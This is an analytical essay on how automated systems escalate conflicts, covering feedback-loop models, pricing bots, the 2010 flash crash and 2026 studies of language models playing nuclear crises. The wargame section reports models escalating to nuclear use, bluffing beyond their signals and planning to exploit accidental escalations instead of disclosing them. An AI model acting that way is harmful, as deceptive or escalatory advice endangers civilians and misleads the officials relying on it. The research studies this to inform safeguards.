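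If each side overestimates the other's attacks by 10 per cent, A answers with 1.32 times the true severity and B with 0.88 times. The loop gain rises to 1.16 and the attacks double in severity about every five rounds, although neither side has become more aggressive. Because the original gain was close to 1, an overestimate of just over 2 per cent on each side would have been enough to make the attacks escalate.

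This calculation does not depend on how long a round takes. The growing exchange reaches ten times its original severity in about 15 rounds, which is 15 days if a round takes a day and 15 seconds if a round takes a second. Faster machines therefore don't make a stable exchange unstable by themselves, but they leave leaders less time to stop a growing one.

In the third version, both sides perceive correctly but adapt. Each side counts an exchange as lost if the other's reply was more severe than the attack it answered, and raises its own multiplier by 5 per cent after each loss. B loses the first exchange, because A answers its 8 with 9.6. B's multiplier rises from 0.8 to 0.84, which already pushes the loop gain above 1, to 1.008. After five losses B's multiplier is above 1, so A starts to lose exchanges too, and both multipliers then rise every round.

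| Severity of A's attacks | Start | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate perception, fixed responses | 10 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 10% overestimates, fixed responses | 10 | 13.5 | 21.1 | 44.7 |
| Accurate perception, 5% increase after each loss | 10 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 124 |

Anyone who watched only the first two rounds would probably judge the adaptive pair to be stable.

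Adaptation can also stop an exchange from escalating. Suppose the two sides that overestimate each other both cut their responses by 5 per cent each time the fighting grows. The loop gain falls from 1.16 to 1.05 after the first cut and to 0.95 after the second, and the exchange begins to die down.

In the first half of the twentieth century, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson built a related model of arms races. In his model, the expense of arming slows each side's buildup, and the race is stable if this slowing effect outweighs the two sides' reactions to each other. The simpler model here leaves out this effect and at least three other things that matter in real conflicts.

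A threshold for responding can end an exchange. If neither side answers an attack below 9, the first exchange ends when B replies with 8. But a threshold can also make a response jump, as happened in RAND's wargame once people had died.

Stocks are limited too. If A had 500 units of force to use, it would run out at its fifteenth attack in the exchange with a gain of 1.16. A might then stop or turn to a more destructive weapon it had been holding back.

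The multipliers are also defined in the model as properties of machines, but leaders can usually change them. For example, Trump called off air strikes on Iran in 2019, which stopped the exchange of lethal force at the first step, regardless of what any software would have recommended.

### Two pricing programs

Little of this applied to the two Amazon pricing programs that Altmann and Sauer cite, because sellers can raise a listed price for free and nobody was watching these prices. In AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague tried to buy *The Making of a Fly* and found two new copies listed for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rule each seller was using. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price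 to 1.270589 times profnath's.

The loop gain was about 1.268, so the prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day. At that rate, bordeebook's price would take about seven weeks to climb from $135 to its peak of $23.7 million. Each rule was reasonable by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to undercut its competitor slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and added a margin because it would have to buy a copy elsewhere if a customer ordered one.

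The price spiral between profnath and bordeebook shows that two individually harmless rules can be unstable together, and that one side can end the spiral alone. When profnath's price dropped to $106.23, bordeebook's rule cut its price to $134.97. The case is not evidence about adaptation or machine speed, because neither program learned anything and each loop took a day.

### The flash crash

Machine speed mattered more on 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell by a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume,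 whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using people as well as programs.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, Marron (2010) identifies this loop as the cause of the crash. The 9 per cent rule gives a rough estimate of when such a loop grows. If each contract the fund sells leads to *n* contracts of trading within a minute, the fund will sell 0.09 × *n* more in the next minute, which exceeds the original sale once *n* is above 11. Near the bottom of the crash, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

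The fund's selling cannot by itself explain the fall in prices. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low point and the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, after a brief automatic halt. It was therefore selling more than twice as fast while prices were recovering. Buyers had become scarce by the low point, when waiting orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

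Individual shares then fell for a related reason. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data for errors. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but it removed another buyer from the market, and some shares sold for a penny.

Later research disputes how much the fast programs were to blame. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every account's E-Mini trades over four days and found that high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash but not caused it. The regulators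 drew partly on an early version of this work, so the two accounts are not independent. In its warning of a flash war, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law overstates the evidence by calling these programs the "primary drivers".

Another dispute concerns the links between markets. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that a link between markets had broken. Traders normally buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which spreads a large sale over many markets. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares for which this trading broke down first were also the first to crash. If this account is right, the seller did so much damage because one market had to absorb the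 sale alone, and closer links would have reduced the harm.

US authorities also accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he never meant to fulfil. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* describes a simulation by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who thought it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. Their simulated market became unstable when buyers and sellers were scarce.

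The crash is therefore reasonable evidence that programs with fixed rules can make a shock worse when little is left to absorb it. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because the fastest programs kept trading as usual after the market had changed.

### Price jumps too fast for people

People had at least a few minutes to react to the flash crash. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for much shorter events, in which a share price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* reports that they found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

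These events became much more common at durations too short for people to intervene. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a preprint by the team, puts the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for upward spikes. Neil Johnson, the physicist who led the work, thought programs running at this speed were more likely to adopt the same behaviour and attack one part of the market together. In a university press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), he called such a group a "cyber mob" and suggested the idea might also apply to cyberwarfare.

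Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, offer a different explanation. They studied 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, including 492 on a single day of frenzied trading. The largest price jumps usually came with light trading, whereas they should have come with heavy trading if programs had been reacting to each other. The gap between buying and selling prices had also begun to widen before the event started. The researchers think traders cancelled their orders and left gaps in the available orders, so that a single purchase or sale, whether by a person or a machine, could move the price a long way.

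This evidence is hard to reconcile with a mob, at least for most events. However, Henrichs and colleagues lacked full records of the waiting orders and do not rule out other causes. The evidence suggests that an exchange between armed forces could jump suddenly without a high loop gain. A single attack could cause such a jump if the side it hit had no spare radar or reserve force and had to respond at once.

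### How learning could raise the loop gain

A system that learns tends to repeat whatever its reward favours. Suppose a strong reply to an attack wins the local fight 70 per cent of the time and leads to a wider war 2 per cent of the time, while a mild reply wins 50 per cent of the time and leads to war 0.5 per cent of the time. Software rewarded only for local wins will learn the strong reply. The mild reply is better if a wider war is more than about 13 times as bad as a local win is good. Adding a penalty for war to the reward may not be enough, because a system that learns only from its own experience cannot learn to avoid war until one of its replies has led to one. After 50 strong replies, there is a 36 per cent chance that none has yet led to war.

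Learning can also go wrong when conditions change. Suppose warning software compares a rival's daily patrols with their average over the previous 30 days, and raises an alarm when they are 50 per cent above it. A rival that adds 1 per cent a day can nearly triple its patrols in 100 days without setting off the alarm, because the average rises too and the patrols stay only about 16 per cent above it. A rival that normally flies ten patrols a day will set it off immediately by flying 16 for a routine exercise. By adapting to gradual change, the software can miss a dangerous build-up and still raise an alarm over a harmless exercise.

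Tests may miss a spiral because it takes two sides to produce one. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of research on groups that combine people and machines, concludes that nobody can deduce such a group's behavior from its people or its machines alone.

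## What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers can study both sides of an exchange at once by having language models play rival governments. The games are easy to repeat, and the models write down a reason for every move, though the stated reason may not be what produced it. The games matter mainly because similar models already help military staffs sort intelligence and propose options, though hardly anyone proposes letting such a model make nuclear decisions.

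The first two studies appeared in 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps that followed no clear pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the violent and nuclear ones as rare outliers. In the other study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts and that the framing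 of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Newer models have since replaced all those tested in both studies.

### Twenty-one crises

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, wanted longer games in which players could build reputations and learn about each other. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

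On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and its rival's honesty, then forecast the rival's next move. It then announced a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a severity score, such as 80 for a full conventional assault, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

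No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their moves. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they expect any concession to ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a concession usually meant losing territory. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game. The victory conditions took no account of civilian deaths. League and Dawson's objection that wargames push players towards action applies strongly here.

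Payne reports two different results from this study as 95 per cent, so the figure is easy to misquote. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Also in 20, at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. The second result may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because Payne sets the threshold at a score of 450, and two of the actions above it, at 850 and 950, are threats against an enemy's homeland. Claude once chose the threat at 850 and described this as "staying below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and a model chose it in only one of those cases.

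Severe actions seldom made a rival back down. After an action that scored 450 or more, the rival chose a milder one next in only 4 of 28 cases, according to an appendix. The main text gives a slightly higher rate. The other side made a milder move after 27 per cent of 285 conditional threats. Payne gives no rate for turns without a threat, so these numbers don't show that threats backfire.

Which models played each other also made a large difference. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going above 125. This is only one game per pairing, but the difference is what one would expect if the loop gain depends on both sides' responses.

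### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns at the latest, and whoever then held more territory won. GPT-5.2's median peak score rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 with one. It reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one.

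If deadlines made no difference, these nine crossings would be split this unevenly by chance only about once in 140 times, even if GPT-5.2's game against itself is counted only once. With a deadline, GPT-5.2's average score across all its moves rose from 78 to 200. The other two models' scores barely changed, with Claude's going from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180. The deadline therefore made GPT-5.2 about as aggressive as its rivals already were.

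GPT-5.2's rivals had learned to expect restraint. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini lost two games just after citing GPT-5.2's habit of signalling stronger action than it took. Both models had read GPT-5.2's record correctly, but that record poorly predicted its behaviour in the last few turns.

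Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. In one scenario with a deadline, players read that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, they read that defeat would destroy their government and that "all options must be considered". Either text could encourage a nuclear strike even without a deadline. In an appendix, Payne mentions earlier rounds of the "total annihilation" scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still held back. That comparison would help isolate the deadline's effect, but he gives no figures for it.

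A fixed last turn also removes an important reason for restraint, because the rival has no later turn in which to retaliate. GPT-5.2's justification for a nuclear strike on the final turn of one game was that there was "no future turn to recover". A real government would still face the threat of retaliation from the other side's submarines.

The deadline limited only the number of moves and did not reduce the time a model had to work on each one. The games are therefore evidence about what a model does when its instructions describe a last chance, which is close to the position of a president who hears that he will lose his missiles in ten minutes. They provide no direct evidence about machine speed.

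Payne suspects that during training, human raters taught GPT-5.2 to avoid aggressive answers, and that this set a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out. He can't test this from outside OpenAI. Whatever the cause, a model that passes an evaluation with no deadline may still fail when there is one.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear signal or anything more severe, the simulation could replace that action with one that was one to three steps harsher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how much risk of miscalculation the model had reported. The simulation then told that model the escalation was accidental, but showed its rival only the harsher action.

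Such accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, or 86 per cent. That rate mostly reflects the rule that each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident. Under this rule, a game with 19 such actions has an 86 per cent chance of at least one accident, however careful the players are. The observed rate does not estimate how often real forces would malfunction or how often the models made mistakes.

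Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation raised them by the full three steps. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn 4 of the scenario about a feared first strike.

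The models' instructions prompted them to consider telling the rival about an accident, but none did so. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. Gemini predicted that an accident would make it look more willing to take risks than it was, and Claude wrote that one might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Human governments can also be slow to explain accidents, as India was after its stray missile in 2022.

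Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the other side had a "consistent escalation bias" and that its signals were unreliable. Gemini treated another of Claude's accidents as part of a pattern in which Claude did more than it had announced. Payne compares this with the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. It also resembles Jervis's finding that leaders overestimate how planned a rival's conduct is.

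The simulation made this mistake hard to avoid. It showed each player a record of the rival's signals and actions, labelled large mismatches between the two as major escalation, and kept the worst on a list headed "significant past deceptions", so a big enough accident would have been listed as a deception. The intelligence briefings also described one of the two leaders as erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk.

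A player who assumed intent would also often have been right. Claude went beyond its signal in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions that scored above 200. Suppose a rival deliberately exceeds its signals 60 per cent of the time, and accidents make 10 per cent of its moves more escalatory than it intended. About one in six of the moves that exceed its signals would then involve an accident. If the rival deliberately exceeds its signals 5 per cent of the time, the share rises to about two in three. Frequent bluffing therefore makes real accidents harder to recognise, and a player with an honest record has the best chance of being believed when it reports one.

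### One model, very different launch rates

Two other tests in 2026 included GPT-5.2. The first, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in a board game over a scarce resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, its opponent could not retaliate, and a launch always won the game without penalty. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance and let the model decide the tenth and last. The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it contained nothing about civilians or morality.

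Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 escalation scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, based on research about past crises. Eight models each recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models answered every question five times and were not competing in a game.

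| Test | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long game against another model | Scored 450 or more in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Game with a fixed last turn | Scored 450 or more in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | One move against a rival that cannot retaliate | Launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with no score | Chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers |

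Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. Payne reports how many games included at least one severe action, but by his figures at most about one move in nine scored 450 or more. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the rules. Touchent's prompt made launching free and asked for a win, and GPT-5.2 launched even when Alpha already led by 55 per cent of the resource to 10. These tests therefore do not establish a single rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear strikes.

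The language of the instructions also affected how often models launched, at least for those that sometimes held back. Touchent ran each scenario 30 times in each of four languages. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese, but when Alpha was losing badly the rates were 97 and 90 per cent. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of the English runs, 13 per cent of the Japanese runs and all of the French and Portuguese runs. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in every language.

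Claude had translated the prompts, so differences in wording might explain some of this. To check, Touchent kept the prompt for the winning scenario in English and added an instruction to write all analysis in a particular language. Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when that language was English and 37 per cent when it was Japanese, a gap that translation cannot explain. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Adding the apparently harmless instruction to write the analysis in English also more than doubled the launch rate for the same English prompt, from 40 per cent to 93 per cent.

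Models in the benchmark also gave inconsistent advice. All five answers to an identical escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If five officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will receive that recommendation, and that officer may not know that the others received milder advice.

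Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. When that country was North Korea, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States in the same situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since it may partly reflect differences in real nuclear doctrine. But an analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move would start with a high estimate of the danger and so find a weak alarm more convincing. In an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, so the pattern may depend on the models or the questions.

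### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can do a lot to control escalation. They reran the neutral scenario from Rivera's study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed only the settings and prompts that an ordinary user could.

Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut it by 28 per cent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent, so in this case asking it to think about the problem helped more than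 giving it information.

With the de-escalation prompt, no games included nuclear actions, down from about six in ten. Some escalation remained, and the average escalation score on the last simulated day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without any changes.

These are useful results for such simple measures, but they come from one small model, one peaceful starting point and ten games per condition. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so they cannot tell whether the milder players were prudent or gave too much away. They also did not test a deadline, the condition under which GPT-5.2's restraint disappeared. If a short instruction can make a model milder, another can presumably make it harsher, as Touchent's request for English analysis did by accident.

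Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but the model can still repeat a bad recommendation. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, though in only 1.9 per cent of cases.

### Advice to a person who decides

A high rate of escalation is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same briefings and options that students had used in four classroom simulations. The simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire.

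The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each question had three to six options, so guessing would have matched the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. A second class of students might also have disagreed with the first, but Solopova and colleagues did not test this. The students were also not experienced officials.

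Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation over time is not unique to machines. The models still explained their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. GPT-5.2 similarly described a nuclear attack in careful language about military targets. A commander who judged a recommendation by its tone could easily miss that it had become more severe.

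In the benchmark, nuclear use was rare for every model, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Jensen and colleagues worry that software which readily offers such threats could make them seem normal. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem because it left out private messages, consultation with allies and requests for more information. When the researchers reran a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. They usually proposed a combination of the listed options or attached conditions to one, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

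Deployed software may also behave differently from these models because it has its own instructions, documents and tools. Tests of Claude Sonnet through a public interface are weak evidence of what a version inside Maven would recommend. An armed force would need to test the configured system, ask each question many times, and vary details that should not change the answer. It would also need to vary the deadline, because an officer who tells the software that the president has seven minutes gives it relevant information but may also change how aggressive its advice is.

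None of these studies gave a model's advice to a human leader who then had to decide. Payne's models played the leaders, and nobody could overrule them. Real leaders might reject an aggressive recommendation, or automation bias might lead them to accept it. To find out, researchers would have to give some experienced players the model's advice and others none, then compare what the two groups ordered.

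## Which safeguards add time or loosen the coupling?

An experienced official who distrusts a model's advice can act on that doubt only if there is still time and the response has not begun. Governments and researchers have proposed many ways to provide that time and to keep a response from starting before the official can act, as well as ways to correct a misreading after it has happened. Most have a drawback, because a safeguard that delays a mistaken response also delays a justified one.

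### Adding time

A government that drops launch on warning gives up the option of firing its land-based missiles before an attack lands. In Blair's timeline, this removes the president's deadline at minute 17 and lets him wait until at least minute 27, when any warheads would land. Under Barrett and colleagues' assumptions, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved by then, compared with 14 per cent at the earlier deadline. The number of unresolved alarms in a 30-day crisis would fall from about 1.6 to about 0.1.

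If the United States gave up launch on warning, a real attack might destroy its missiles in their silos. American submarines could still retaliate, but only if someone with authority survived and could contact them, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) also write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that a state afraid of falling behind in AI may adopt launch on warning to preserve its deterrent.

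De-alerting makes a quick launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 older missiles that were already due for retirement. Mikhail Gorbachev responded by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert. Neither leader waited for a new treaty.

Critics of de-alerting worry about a race to undo it. Suppose one side needs 24 hours to put its warheads back on its missiles and the other needs 12. If both start together, the faster side has ready missiles for 12 hours while the slower side has none. This gives the slower side a reason to start at the first sign of trouble, and its rival may see the work and take it for preparation to attack. Keeping some submarines ready at sea would reduce this danger but leave some weapons on alert.

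Survivable forces reduce the pressure to strike first in Schelling's model. If Horowitz is right, they also reduce the temptation to automate recklessly. But they are expensive, and the states that most need them are often the least able to afford them. A rival may also see new submarines or mobile launchers as a build-up.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI relies partly on research into how quickly drivers of automated cars can grasp a traffic situation. They cannot form even a minimal picture of it in less than about three seconds, and after about seven, extra time helps less and less.

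The rule would probably help mainly by making someone justify removing the person. Five seconds gives very little protection against error. ARI itself argues that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. It puts the 2003 Tornado shootdown in that category, but the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired at a friendly aircraft.

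The exemption would presumably also cover many air-defence systems, the kind of weapon involved in the mistaken shootdowns of 1988, 2003, 2020 and 2024. Without the exemption, a ship with 30 seconds to stop a sea-skimming missile would lose five of those seconds.

Five-second decisions would not stop a spiral either. In the earlier model's growing exchange, both sides overestimate each other's attacks by 10 per cent. If each attack takes one second to arrive and each decision takes one second, the attacks become ten times as severe in about a minute. With five-second decisions, this takes about three minutes.

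### Loosening the coupling

Requiring two independent sensors to agree before a response prevents a single fault from triggering it. If each gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 quiet periods, both will do so only once in a million. But if each catches 99 per cent of attacks, the pair will miss about 2 per cent instead of 1. An enemy could also block the response by blinding one sensor. A government can limit this risk by taking precautions when one sensor gives an alarm but launching only when both do.

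A manual step between warning and firing can also loosen the coupling if the crew understands it. After the Tornado shootdown, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person had to act before they could fire. According to ARI, the officer directing the battery in the second fatal shootdown ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or forgot, that this would start an automatic engagement.

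Commanders can also limit how much an automated system may fire, how fast and over what area. In the growing exchange, if A's software needs a person's approval for any attack above severity 15, growth stops in the third round unless someone approves. B need not adopt a limit, because it responds only to the severity it perceives. But a ship that may fire only ten interceptors automatically could be overwhelmed by 30 missiles, so these limits suit attacks and reprisals better than a ship's self-defence.

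One way to separate a warning from a visible response is to ask the four questions in the RSIS commentary. The table applies them roughly to the five kinds of response the commentary distinguishes.

| Response | Visible to the rival? | Easy to reverse? | Creates a commitment? | Narrows later options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal alert, such as waking senior officers | Rarely | Yes | No | No |
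| Reversible readiness, such as recalling crews | Sometimes | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Military movement, such as sending a fleet to sea | Yes | Slowly | Somewhat | Yes |
| Public signal, such as an ultimatum | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Alliance commitment, such as a promise to fight | Usually | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

Governments would have to sort their standing procedures this way before a crisis, to avoid another needless take-off like the one by Pacific Command's airborne command post in June 1980. RSIS concedes that delay can be unacceptably risky. Secrecy also has drawbacks. A government that wants to deter an attack may need its rival to see its preparations, and a rival that discovers hidden preparations may assume the worst.

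### Why a trading halt is hard to copy

During the flash crash of 2010, the futures exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. For most of the trading day, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index now triggers a 15-minute pause across the whole American share market. Such pauses happened four times in March 2020.

A trading halt works because one exchange runs the computers that match buyers with sellers. The exchange can stop everyone at the same moment, check that nobody is trading and restart everyone together. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did after the flash crash by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

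Rivals at war have no such authority above them, as Altmann and Sauer stressed, so each would have to stop its own forces and trust the other to do the same. If one side pauses alone for a minute while its rival can attack every two seconds, it could suffer 30 attacks, and losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed afterwards.

Expecting a halt can do harm, even in a market. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, after they had ended trading early on two days. Some traders had apparently rushed to sell before the market shut. A commander who expected a ceasefire in ten minutes might likewise hurry to attack before it began.

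Halts are more practical within one armed force. If the Gettysburg's crew had needed fresh authorisation after its first shot at an "unknown" contact, it might not have fired the second missile. The same rule could have been fatal against a real salvo, so it would make most sense where friendly aircraft are known to be nearby.

### Correcting misreadings

A government may also have time to explain itself. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the US aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was joining the Arab–Israeli war.

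Hotlines are cheap and do not slow a defence, but they work only if somebody answers and believes the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even an official who is willing to talk may need longer to find out what happened than a missile takes to arrive.

Launch notices can prevent some alarms. A 1988 agreement commits the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) to announce long-range ballistic missile launches at least 24 hours ahead. Such notices work only if they reach the radar crews, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests, but not cruise missile tests. Accidental launches, such as India's firing of a BrahMos cruise missile, cannot be announced in advance.

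The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which covered close encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, prohibited simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also set up regular meetings at which the navies could discuss incidents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz judges that the agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. He suggests a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which states would share information about deployments and accidents.

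Sailors cannot see how much autonomy a drone has the way they can see where a gun is pointing. Horowitz therefore expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He also notes that disclosure could reveal military capabilities or help a rival improve its own systems. One way to avoid both problems would be to regulate only visible behaviour. For example, a rule could require drone boats to keep a minimum distance from other ships and hold the owner responsible for any violation, whether a person or software was steering.

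China and the United States have had a forum for naval and air safety since 1998. Its meetings stopped in August 2022, after US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The two sides met again in Shanghai in November 2026 and agreed on an agenda for 2027. The forum might be a natural place to discuss drones, but it stopped meeting for 20 months just when tension had made it more useful.

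### The rules in late 2026

US Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires autonomous weapons to stay within the time and area their commanders intend, and to stop or request further input if they cannot. The directive does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems. They propose that a named person be accountable for each engagement, that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and that the software keep a readable record of its reasoning. The reviews would take many staff hours at the pace reported in Iran. The reasons a model states may also not be the ones that produced its recommendation.

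Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June on human responsibility and skills in military AI, but Congress had not passed either, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

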